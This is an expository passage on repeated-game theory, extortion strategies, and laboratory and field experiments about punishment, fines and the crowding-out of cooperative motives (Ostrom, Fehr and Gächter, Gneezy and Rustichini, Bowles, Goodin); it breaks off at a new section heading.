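Retaliation can sustain many arrangements besides mutual cooperation. The folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes them. If players are patient enough, almost any set of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that the game can produce those payoffs and each player gets more than he could guarantee himself alone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee himself an average payoff of 1 by always defecting.

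An unfair bargain can meet this test. Suppose one player always cooperates while the other defects every second round. The first averages 1.5 and the second 4. If any departure from the pattern brings permanent mutual defection, then at a δ of 0.9 the exploited player does best to keep cooperating, since 1.5 is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Endless mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects it can only lose by cooperating alone. The theorem gives no reason to expect the good outcome over these. Which one people reach depends on something else, such as custom, negotiation or who happened to move first.

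Some of these equilibria benefit the players at everyone else's expense. In the painting auction, the bidder who had agreed to offer 5 could have broken his promise and bid 80. If the two bidders meet at an auction every month, the threat of honest bidding next month may deter him. The same reasoning applies to guards who share out the treasure, and to an inspector who takes a yearly bribe from the same firm. A designer who wants honest inspections may therefore want to rotate inspectors between firms, so that no inspector deals with the same firm for long.

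### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can impose an unequal division with a simple strategy that remembers only the last round. The strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. In the strategies they named zero-determinant, the player chooses these probabilities so that a determinant in the formula for the two scores becomes zero, whatever the opponent does. This creates a fixed linear relation between the scores.

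An extortioner uses this to make her gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 a multiple of her opponent's gain. For a multiple of three, she can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after he alone defected, 7/26 after she alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She then averages about 3.73 and he averages 1.91, so her gain of 2.73 is three times his 0.91. If he always defects, both end up with 1. When he cooperates more to raise his own score, he also raises hers, and a longer memory would not help him. Tit-for-tat is also a zero-determinant strategy, with a multiple of one.

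The victim can refuse, which leaves both players worse off, and hope that the extortioner lowers her demand. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal works only if the extortioner is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", the victim loses by resisting.

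Extortion does badly once it spreads. When two extortioners meet, each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so they earn 1 each. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution, though it can help cooperation get started. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart, 2013) identifies "generous" zero-determinant strategies, which forgive defectors. In all but the smallest populations, these strategies resist replacement by others and can displace any zero-determinant strategy that does not cooperate. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first when Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant and related strategies to Axelrod's second field.

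These results offer less reassurance about two rival states or a handful of large firms. Extortion fails in evolving populations because successful strategies spread and extortioners begin to meet one another, which does not happen when the same two rivals keep playing. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that, in laboratory games between people and computers, extortion earned more than generosity when play was long enough and people knew their opponent was a machine. This fits Press and Dyson's argument, because people have little reason to hold out against a program that cannot give in.

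### Mistakes and forgiveness

Retaliation punishes accidents as well as cheating. A shipment may go astray, or an inspector may misread an instrument. If each player's move goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, mistakes alone have about an even chance of triggering permanent retaliation by round 35.

Tit-for-tat copes with mistakes only a little better. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a very long match, the four possible outcomes occur equally often and the players average 2.25, the same as if both had tossed coins, however rare the mistakes are. When Knight and colleagues introduced a 1 per cent error rate into Axelrod's second tournament, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent of moves. With these errors, Borufsen's program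 came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* lists the next two champions after tit-for-tat, and both can recover from errors. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after some of the other player's defections. If it forgives one defection in three, a single mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. After a mistake, both players defect once, earn 1 each, and return to cooperation. But against someone who always defects, it cooperates every second round, so the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, as much as an honest partner would earn.

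Generous tit-for-tat can forgive at most one defection in three before an occasional breach becomes profitable. A player who defects once gains 2. If he then cooperates and the other player retaliates, he earns 0 in that round instead of 3. With a two-in-three chance of retaliation, his expected loss is 2, so even a very patient player only breaks even. An adversarial partner can exploit the allowance for accidents by passing off deliberate breaches as mistakes, which gives the other side a reason to spend resources on evidence about how a breach happened as well as whether it did.

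### Groups, and who does the punishing

Reciprocity becomes harder to sustain as a group grows. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* attributes this to players' mistakes and to the very limited control that each player has over the others. If 50 herders each overgraze by accident in 1 per cent of seasons, at least one of them does so in about two seasons out of five. The group will hardly ever cooperate if it retaliates against every breach, but if it ignores isolated breaches, a member can overgraze deliberately and go unpunished as long as no one else does.

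Retaliation in a group also harms people who didn't cheat. When one of two herders overgrazes to punish the other for overgrazing, he harms only the cheat. In a group of 50, he also harms the 48 who kept the agreement, and they may retaliate in turn. The group needs a penalty that falls only on the culprit, such as a fine or a boycott, but each member would rather leave the burden of imposing it to a neighbour, just as each of the two herders wanted the other to pay the watchman.

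This second-order free riding does not arise when two players retaliate by defecting, because the one who retaliates gains by it. The group could punish members who fail to punish, and the folk theorem allows such an equilibrium if members are patient. But members would then have to observe who failed to punish as well as who overgrazed, and someone would have to punish those who let the non-punishers off, so the regress of guardians returns even without official guardians.

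### Last rounds and decisive leads

The threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter defection in a round that both players know is the last, so both will defect in it whatever has happened before. Good behaviour in the second-to-last round therefore cannot earn a reward in the last, and both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the players know the number of rounds, and that cooperation becomes possible when they cannot anticipate it.

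People do not carry this reasoning all the way back to the first round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither trained nor untrained players followed the argument. In Axelrod's first tournament, where everyone knew that matches lasted 200 rounds, most of the leading programs cooperated with each other to the end. Two did not, and each beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the score that 198 rounds of cooperation and two closing defections would produce. The same two programs overtook tit-for-tat when Rapoport and colleagues changed the format. For his second tournament, Axelrod told entrants that each move had a 0.00346 probability of being the last, which corresponds to a δ of more than 0.99. Outside a tournament, a party may learn privately that it is about to leave,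 as when a firm's owners decide to close it, and its partner then cannot foresee the last round.

A party may also expect to become so strong that retaliation no longer hurts it, a possibility that models of AI races take up. Suppose a breach has a probability *q* of putting the cheat in a position where it earns *W* per round whatever the other side does. If the attempt fails, it earns *P* forever. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

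*R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ[*qW* + (1 − *q*)*P*].

For a very patient party, with δ close to 1, this means *q* can be at most (*R* − *P*)/(*W* − *P*). With the usual payoffs and a *W* of 21, the limit is 2/20, or one chance in ten. If the chance is one in five, a breach yields an average of 5 per round, compared with 3 for cooperating, so the agreement fails at every value of δ. Patience normally supports cooperation, but here a patient party gives the prize as much weight as the punishment.

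The weaker party can do the same calculation. If it expects its rival's *q* to pass the limit next year, it has reason to break the agreement this year, while it can still retaliate effectively, and the rival has reason to expect that. Threatening a harsher response helps only in cases where the bid for dominance fails. Early detection can help more because it may let the weaker party respond before the lead becomes decisive, which lowers *q*.

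## Laboratory experiments on agreements and punishment

If every member of a group would rather leave punishment to someone else, we would expect nobody to punish. We would also expect unenforced promises to have no effect, because a selfish player gains by breaking them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested both predictions in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

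### Eight players and a shared resource

In every round, each of eight players received 10 tokens, or 25 in a second version. They divided the tokens between a safe activity with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group put more in. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, set out the payoffs. If a player puts *x* tokens into the resource and the whole group puts in *X*, she earns

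18*x* − 0.25*xX*

more than she would have earned from the safe activity alone. The group's extra earnings are therefore 18*X* − 0.25*X*², which peaks at 324 when *X* is 36. But a selfish player ignores the effect of her tokens on the others' returns. If the other seven put in 8 each, her own best choice is also 8, so the Nash equilibrium is a total of 64 tokens. The group then earns only 128, or 39 per cent of the maximum, and at 72 tokens the extra earnings vanish.

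The group earns the most when each player puts in 4.5 tokens, which earns each of them 40.5. If seven players do this, the eighth can earn about 76 by putting in all 10 of her tokens. In the second version, where she has 25 tokens, she can earn about 102 by putting in 20, so the temptation is much stronger.

When players could neither talk nor punish, theory predicted the group totals well. Falk and colleagues report final-round averages between 60 and 78 tokens. But few players calculated as the theory assumes, and hardly any put in the predicted 8 tokens. According to Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998), players followed rules of thumb, such as putting in more when the last round's return had beaten the safe activity and less when it had not. Use of the resource therefore rose until returns collapsed, then fell and rose again. Peter Deadman later programmed artificial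 players with similar rules and saw the same pattern.

### Talk, fines and a choice of fines

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives average results for the 25-token version. The table shows extra earnings as a percentage of the maximum and how often players put in more than they had agreed.

| Condition | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines | Agreements broken |
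|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21 | 21 | no agreement |
| One discussion | 55 | 55 | 25 |
| A discussion before every round | 73 | 73 | 13 |
| Imposed fines, no talk | 37 | 9 | no agreement |
| Imposed fines, one discussion | 85 | 67 | not given |
| Discussion, then fines the players chose | 93 | 90 | 4 |

Talk alone helped a great deal, although promises were not binding. Players used it to work out the best total and share out the tokens, but information was not the main benefit. When a researcher named Moir told players the best joint strategy, their behaviour changed for only one round. Talk also let players exchange promises and scold anyone who broke them. They could see only the group's total, so they did not know who the culprit was, but Ostrom found that a remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough. With 10 tokens and a discussion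 before every round, groups reached 99 per cent of the maximum.

In the experiments with fines, everyone could see what each numbered player had put in. A player could then pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Contrary to the prediction, players did this often, and more often when the fee was low. They mostly fined the heaviest users, who then cut back, and earnings before costs rose from 21 to 37 per cent of the maximum.

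Each fine takes money from two players, the one who pays a fee to impose it and the one who is fined, and the experimenters keep both amounts. A fine benefits the group only if the improvement in later behaviour is worth more than the fee and fine combined. Here the improvement was worth 16 percentage points, while the fees and fines cost 28. Players had no chance to agree on what counted as overuse, and some who were fined retaliated against light users, whom they suspected of fining them. It is less clear that groups did worse with fines than they would have without them. Ostrom's earlier summary puts the result without talk or fines at −3 per cent, not 21, and Falk and colleagues describe overall efficiency as similar with and without fines.

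Groups that chose their own fines came close to the optimum and seldom had to use them. This is the most striking result in the table, but it rests on the weakest comparison. The researchers recalled experienced players and let six groups decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four groups adopted fines. The two that did not averaged 56 per cent of the optimum, and their members broke 42 per cent of their agreements. The groups made this choice themselves, so the four may have done better partly because their members already trusted one another enough to agree.

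In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee avoided this problem by choosing which of their 40 groups could vote on conservation rules and which could enforce them with fines. Cooperation was strongest in groups that could do both, and it continued after the researchers took the fines away. It was weakest in groups that could use fines to enforce a rule they had not voted on, weaker than in groups with an imposed rule and no fines. Choosing the rule therefore seems to contribute to cooperation, and the four groups' success does not seem to be due only to self-selection.

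Other researchers have found fines less useful. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) studied a game in which, as in Ostrom's, returns were not proportional to what players put in. Letting players fine each other raised neither cooperation nor earnings, with or without informal agreements, but the agreements themselves worked well. This partly matches the 1992 results. In the table, discussion before every round without fines did better after costs than imposed fines with a single discussion (73 against 67). Only fines that players chose for themselves did better than discussion before every round.

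### Punishing people one will never meet again

Most later experiments replaced the shared resource with a simpler public good. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to contribute to a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group receives 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

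Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used this game in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Participants played ten rounds in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings and ten in which they could not. In groups that stayed together, average contributions were about 38 per cent of the tokens without punishment and 85 per cent with it. In groups that the researchers reshuffled after every round, contributions were about 19 per cent without punishment and 58 per cent with it.

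A selfish player who stays in the same group might punish a free rider to get larger contributions later. To rule out this motive, Fehr and Gächter designed a second experiment, reported in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), in which none of the 240 participants met anyone twice. Participants could pay one unit to take three from someone else. More than four in five punished at least once, and in about three-quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Punished players contributed more in the next round, but they were then in a new group, so the person who had punished them did not benefit.

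It is hard to rule out that participants punished strangers out of a habit that serves their own interests in daily life, where people usually do meet again. However, they clearly noticed whether their group would last, because they contributed much more when it would. Many also said they would feel angry at a free rider, which would explain why they paid to punish without expecting to profit. Whatever its origin, the behaviour doesn't fit a player who weighs the immediate gains and costs.

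### When punishment is worth its cost

Punishment often improves behaviour without raising earnings, as the fines in the 1992 experiment did.

Whether punishment raises earnings can depend on how long the game lasts. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton put people into fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Over 10 rounds, the groups with punishment contributed more but earned less, because they spent so much on punishment. Over 50 rounds, they earned more than the groups without it. Most of the cost came early, while members were establishing that free riders would be punished. After that, the threat was usually enough. Many older experiments had only ten rounds with punishment, so they may understate how worthwhile it is in lasting groups.

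Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under such a system. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), 84 participants in populations of 12 played 30 rounds. Before each round they chose between a community whose members could punish and reward one another and one whose members could do neither. About a third chose the first community at the start. By the end more than nine in ten were in it and contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other community had fallen to almost nothing.

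A selfish player has good reason to make this move, because he earns more among contributors than among free riders, but he has no reason to pay to punish others once he arrives. Many newcomers did so anyway, including people who had been free riding before they moved. Without them, the share of punishers would have kept falling as the community grew. People outside the laboratory may also lack the players' freedom to leave. For example, a fisherman who dislikes the rules of his lake often cannot move to another one.

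Punishment seems to help some groups and harm others. Alsobay and Rand (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss. The features also interact. For example, how much a longer game improves the effect of punishment depends on whether the group can communicate, so the finding about 50 rounds may not hold for every kind of group. Statistical models trained on the results predicted new experiments better than laypeople or experts could, so the variation follows a pattern, even if people have trouble seeing it.

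Reviews of many experiments have found effects in the same direction. *Institutions and Cooperation*, by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, found that sanctions and communication raised cooperation more than any other structural feature it examined. But the review measured only cooperation, so it cannot show how often the costs to the group exceeded the benefits.

### Punishing the cooperators

The revenge against light users in the 1992 experiment was an early sign of a wider problem. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and published the results as *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Students stayed in the same group of four for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The researchers classed a punishment as antisocial if its target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

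Participants in every city punished free riders, but the cities differed enormously in how much participants punished cooperators. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and common in Muscat and Athens. When punishment was available, average contributions were about 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. The rules were identical, so the difference must have come from the participants themselves. Some antisocial punishment was probably revenge for earlier punishment, though people also punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

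Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys showed weaker norms against things like tax evasion, and where the rule of law was weaker. Data from sixteen groups of students cannot establish which causes which, but the pattern suggests that introducing punishment may work poorly where trust is lacking. Similarly, *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013), a review of many experiments, found that punishment raises cooperation more in societies where trust is high.

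In most of these games, players could not find out who had punished them. In Nikos Nikiforakis's *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), players learned who had punished them after the punishment stage and could pay to retaliate. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions fell, and groups earned less than groups that had no punishment. Anonymity had protected punishers in the earlier experiments, but an inspector who signs his report or an employee who complains about her firm often has no such protection.

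### Motives that a knave lacks

Peer punishment runs into second-order free riding, and the laboratory groups escaped it because some members were willing to bear the cost. Falk and colleagues try to explain how such people can change the behaviour of everyone else. They use a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which some players care only about money and others also dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of *n*, player *i* with earnings π*ᵢ* has the utility

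*Uᵢ* = π*ᵢ* − [α*ᵢ*/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(π*ⱼ* − π*ᵢ*, 0) − [β*ᵢ*/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(π*ᵢ* − π*ⱼ*, 0),

where the sums run over the other players. The weight α measures how much a player minds being behind others, and β how much she minds being ahead. A selfish player has zero for both.

In the four-player public good, one free rider has 44 and three contributors have 24 each. If each unit spent on punishment removes three and the contributors spend 2.5 each, the free rider loses 22.5 and everybody ends up with 21.5. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so the threat of this punishment is enough to make him contribute. In the last round, however, punishing him can't earn the contributors anything, so a selfish contributor would keep her 2.5. If she refuses to pay while the other two punish, she keeps 24, which leaves her 5 behind the free rider and 2.5 ahead of each of her partners.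 A contributor prefers to pay if α + β is more than 1.5. One with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 would do so, partly because she resents the free rider and partly because she doesn't want her partners to bear the cost without her.

The same model explains why fair-minded people achieve so little without punishment. In the game with eight players, they can respond to overuse only by overusing the resource themselves. Falk and colleagues show that a single selfish player then rules out any equilibrium in which all eight show equal restraint. If a quarter of people are selfish, a random group of eight has only a 10 per cent chance of containing no selfish players. Less equal arrangements can survive a few selfish members, but they need a majority of players with unusually strong feelings about fairness. So a selfish minority can determine how everyone behaves when there is no punishment, while a fair-minded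 minority can do so among the same people when punishment is allowed. Talking helps because the game with punishment has both good and bad equilibria, and players can agree on a good one.

Falk and colleagues built this explanation after the results were known, and because α and β can differ between people, it can fit a wide range of behaviour. It does fit one result that a rival model doesn't. In the rival model, people compare themselves only with the group's average, so they would be as willing to punish cooperators as free riders. In most places, they are less willing to punish cooperators.

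This makes peer punishment a poor example of an institution for knaves. It controls selfish players only because other players will pay to punish them, and the rules give the punishers no selfish reason to pay. The institution economises on virtue, in Madison's sense, but it also gives people who enjoy revenge the same power to punish, as the results from Athens and Muscat show.

A group can rely less on this motive if it sets up a penalty that no member has to carry out. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, show that players may form sanctioning institutions in equilibrium. A selfish player can then support a penalty that will bind him, because it will bind the others too. In a laboratory, the experimenter's software reliably imposes the penalty. Outside the laboratory, the group would have to hire someone to impose it, and the guardian problem would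 return.

### Equal players in full view

The software solves several other problems that real enforcers face. In the 1992 experiment with fines, it showed every player's choices accurately and at no cost, and it collected every fine, so nobody could hide a violation, falsify a figure or refuse to pay. The high returns with chosen fines are therefore evidence about self-interested players whose choices are all visible, but they don't show whether fines would restrain adversarial players who can deceive or evade enforcers.

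All eight players also had the same tokens, returns and power to fine, so none was rich enough to ignore a fine or strong enough to frighten the others out of imposing one. Nikiforakis's results suggest that fear of reprisal matters even between equals, and it probably matters more when one party is much stronger.

Players in the 1992 experiment also earned only $15 to $25 for up to an hour and a half. Jin and colleagues found no association between payment and cooperation across the experiments they reviewed, which is somewhat reassuring, but almost no laboratory can offer a participant a year's income for breaking a promise. A comparison within the experiment hints that greater temptation leads to more cheating. With a discussion before every round, players broke 5 per cent of their agreements in the 10-token version and 13 per cent in the 25-token version. Cheats could also hide best in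 these conditions, because the other players saw only the total and never learned who had cheated. The total still revealed that somebody had cheated, whereas a polluter on a large river or a state with a secret laboratory may not leave even that much evidence.

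## Experiments in which fines and controls backfired

The laboratory fines that failed did so because they cost too much or because people used them for revenge. If fines and controls also weaken people's good will, a designer who follows Hume's maxim and assumes that everyone is a knave may cause more people to act like knaves.

### Late parents in Haifa

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind with any child whose parents were late. The contract included no penalty for lateness. The researchers only counted late pickups for the first four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child (about $2.70), on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter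 earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After 12 weeks the researchers cancelled the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled under the fine, from about 5 to about 10 per cent of all pickups, and stayed high after the fine ended. Most parents were still punctual. The centres recorded every late parent, so a low chance of being caught cannot explain why the fine failed.

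Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and said they could not tell from their data which was right. One was that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but the fine made her extra time look like a service they could buy. This explains why lateness persisted after the fine ended only if people who have come to see something as a commodity go on seeing it that way even when its price drops to zero.

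The other explanation is that the fine taught parents how mild the punishment for lateness would be. Parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. When the owner introduced only a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst she would do, and cancelling the fine gave them no reason to think otherwise. Entirely selfish parents would behave this way, so crowding out may not have occurred in this study, even though it is the most famous example.

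A second experiment by the same researchers gives the first explanation some support. They paid people 60 shekels to take an IQ test and offered some of them a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worse than those offered 1 or 3 shekels and those offered no bonus. Fear of a harsher penalty can't explain that result. But both experiments involved very small sums, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have brought the parents in on time.

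### Employers who set a minimum

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested a control that involved no fine. One participant, acting as an employee, chose how much to produce for an employer at his own expense. Beforehand, the employer could either impose a minimum or leave him free to choose any amount. A selfish employee would produce nothing if left free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so imposing a minimum on him could only help the employer. But most employees produced less when the employer imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

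*Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”* (Bowles, 2008), a review of 41 experiments, reports that in one experiment, employers who imposed the lowest of three minimum levels of effort on their employees earned half as much as employers who imposed none. Those who imposed the middle level earned a third less than employers who imposed none. Employers who set a minimum also expected less of their employees. More than half of the employees they controlled then did the least they could, which confirmed the employers' low opinion of them.

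Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran the low and middle versions four more times, with 476 participants. Employees again held back under control, but usually not by enough to cancel what the employer gained from the minimum. The researchers then ran a version in which 228 participants received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time, employees held back by enough to outweigh the employer's gain. People can express resentment without losing money when the stakes are hypothetical, so surveys that ask employees how they would react to monitoring may exaggerate the harm.

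The damage also depends on what the person in control is trying to get. Bowles describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach in which an investor sent money to a partner, said how much he wanted back, and could threaten a fine if the partner returned less. Partners returned the least under threat of a fine and the most when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. The threat reduced the amount returned by only 8 per cent when the investor had asked for an equal split of the gains, but by 38 per cent when he had asked for most of them.

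People who choose the rules may still prefer incentives that backfire, even if they know the full effects, because they can profit from them. In an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter, also in Bowles's review, employers and employees together earned much more under trust than under incentive contracts. But employers who offered the contract that theory recommends made more than twice the profit they made under trust, because they saved more on wages than they lost in effort. The employees earned less than half as much as they did under trust.

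### Ways to lose good will

Economists usually assume that the effect of an incentive simply adds to the effect of conscience. Bowles calls this assumption separability and gives four reasons it can fail. An incentive can lead people to treat a duty as a purchase, as it may have done in Haifa. It can reveal that the person who chose it is greedy or distrustful. It can take away the satisfaction of having acted freely. Over time, it can change what people want.

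The right remedy depends on which of these is the cause. If distrust is the problem, it may help to have someone who doesn't profit from the penalty impose it. If what people want has changed, removing the penalty won't restore the old behaviour.

There is only weak evidence that incentives change people's motives lastingly. In one experiment that Bowles cites, people who had played a public goods game under a very effective incentive contributed 26 per cent less after it ended than people who had never had it. Bowles doubts that experiments lasting a few hours can show how people acquire their motives, which he compares to acquiring an accent. He also reports in *Machiavelli's Mistake* that children under two who had received a toy for helping an adult then helped 40 per cent less often, but they may have been only briefly disappointed at getting no toy.

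In an experiment in rural Colombia, villagers gradually lost their good will after a fine was introduced. Juan Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues asked villagers who lived off a forest to play a game about how much to take from one. For the first eight rounds, with no talking and no fines, they took about halfway between the selfish amount and the best amount for the group. Some groups were then allowed to talk, and they showed more restraint. Others faced inspections and a fine too small to make full restraint the most profitable choice. At first they took close to the group's best amount, but by the last three rounds their choices were almost entirely selfish.

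Bowles concludes that the fine nearly eliminated the villagers' ethical motives. But he measures those motives by how far people depart from the selfish choice, and the fine itself reduced how much a selfish person would take from the forest. The villagers could therefore lose all restraint by his measure without taking more than they had before.

### Incentives that strengthened good motives

In a few of the 41 experiments, incentives and good motives reinforced each other. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan contributed more to a public good when they knew that others would face punishment for not contributing, even though their own incentives had not changed. They apparently wanted to cooperate but didn't want selfish people to exploit them. A penalty can thus encourage willing people to cooperate by removing their fear that others won't.

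A penalty may also work through shame. Bowles thinks shame is why free riders contributed more after strangers punished them, since the strangers had nothing to gain from punishing.

As an example from outside the laboratory, Bowles cites Ireland's modest 2002 tax on plastic bags, after which bag use fell by 94 per cent. He thinks the tax helped make carrying a plastic bag socially unacceptable, but shoppers may also have responded to the price, and the overall fall doesn't separate the two effects. Bowles and other researchers also compared 15 small-scale societies and found that people in the more market-oriented ones made more generous offers to anonymous partners. This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that living with incentives generally makes people selfish, although the comparison cannot show that markets caused the generosity.

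Bowles argues that good policies should keep incentives, which appeal to selfish motives, while also cultivating public-spirited ones. Where an incentive makes behaviour worse, a policy-maker needs another method. But where crowding out only weakens an incentive's effect, the policy-maker may need a larger incentive to reach a given target, such as a vaccination rate.

Brookings' *More virtuous than we think*, a review of Bowles's later book *The Moral Economy*, describes how he would redesign the day-care fine. The centre would first thank parents for being punctual and explain that this lets teachers go home to their families. Punctual parents would share a prize. Late parents would pay a much larger fine, which would go to a "Teacher of the Year", and the centre would announce their names at a party. Parents with a good excuse would not have to pay. Because the proposal changes the message,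 the size of the fine and the publicity together, even a successful trial would not show how much the appeal to good will contributed.

### How much demoralisation is too much

Even where crowding out occurs, it can be too small to make trust the better policy. Goodin (2000), in *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, accepts that Hume is right about contracts if good people stay good under any institutions. He then uses a deliberately simple model to ask how badly enforcement would have to demoralise people before they would do better to trust one another without it.

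An invented example shows how such a calculation works. Of 100 traders, 80 keep their contracts on principle and 20 break them whenever it pays. Without a court, 80 contracts survive. Suppose a court can deter 60 per cent of the unprincipled traders. It then saves another 12 contracts, for a total of 92. But suppose the court also causes a fraction *d* of the principled traders to lose their principles, so that they too keep their word only if the court deters them. The number of contracts kept is now

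80(1 − *d*) + 0.6(20 + 80*d*) = 92 − 32*d*.

This stays above 80 until *d* reaches 12/32, or 37.5 per cent. The court would have to corrupt 30 of the 80 principled traders before simple trust did equally well. More generally, if a fraction *w* of people are principled and the court deters a fraction *e* of the rest, the two policies break even at

*d* = *e*(1 − *w*)/[*w*(1 − *e*)].

The table gives the percentage of principled traders who would have to lose their principles.

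| | Court deters 20% | Court deters 60% | Court deters 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 of 100 principled** | 25 | never | never |
| **80 of 100 principled** | 6 | 38 | never |
| **95 of 100 principled** | 1 | 8 | 47 |

"Never" means that the court does better even if it demoralises everybody, which happens whenever *e* is larger than *w*. Demoralisation is most dangerous when enforcement is weak and most people are already honest. The day-care centres were close to this case, since about 95 per cent of pickups were already on time and the fine was too small to deter many parents. An adversarial trader who learns to deceive the court lowers *e*, which also makes demoralisation more dangerous. With 80 principled traders, a drop in *e* from 60 to 20 per cent reduces the tolerable loss from 38 to 6 per cent.

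The example favours the court by ignoring what it costs and by treating *e* as independent of *d*. If the court relies on principled people to report breaches and judge them honestly, demoralisation will weaken enforcement too. Closing the court could also be worse than never having had one. If it had corrupted a quarter of the principled traders, 84 contracts would survive while it operated, but only 60 after it closed.

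### From people to firms

The participants in these experiments were individuals deciding for themselves, but many regulators fine companies. In a company, only the staff can feel insulted or ashamed, and there is some evidence of how staff react to controls from their employer.

In December 2001, Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days because sick calls clustered on Mondays and Fridays. According to Bowles, the number of firefighters calling in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold. The commissioner then cancelled the firefighters' holiday bonuses, and over the following year their sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. Bowles thinks many of them felt insulted, though some may have treated the limit as an allowance. He believes a heavier penalty would have stopped the false sick calls, but doubts it could have produced bravery or other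 qualities that are hard to measure.

Brookings repeats a similar story from Bowles's book, told by Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard about General Electric. General Electric guarded its tools closely, and many employees stole them to prove that the distrust was justified. Packard left his own storerooms open. If he was right about the employees' motives, guarding the tools had turned ordinary employees into adversaries. But Packard was explaining why his own company was better, and his account includes no count of thefts at either firm.

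Evidence about staff and their employer does not show how a company responds to an outside regulator, though some of the mechanisms probably carry over better than others. The second explanation of the Haifa results applies even to managers who have no moral scruples. If they fear an unspecified punishment, they may become bolder once they see a short list of affordable fines. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping a much harsher penalty available and making that clear from the start.

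The effect of distrust is harder to predict. A safety engineer who resents an inspector may do only what the rules require. She may instead welcome the inspector, because a rule backed by a penalty helps her argue with a manager who wants to cut corners. She would then resemble the Hokkaido students, who cooperated more once they knew that selfish people would not get away with it.

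## Field comparisons of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems

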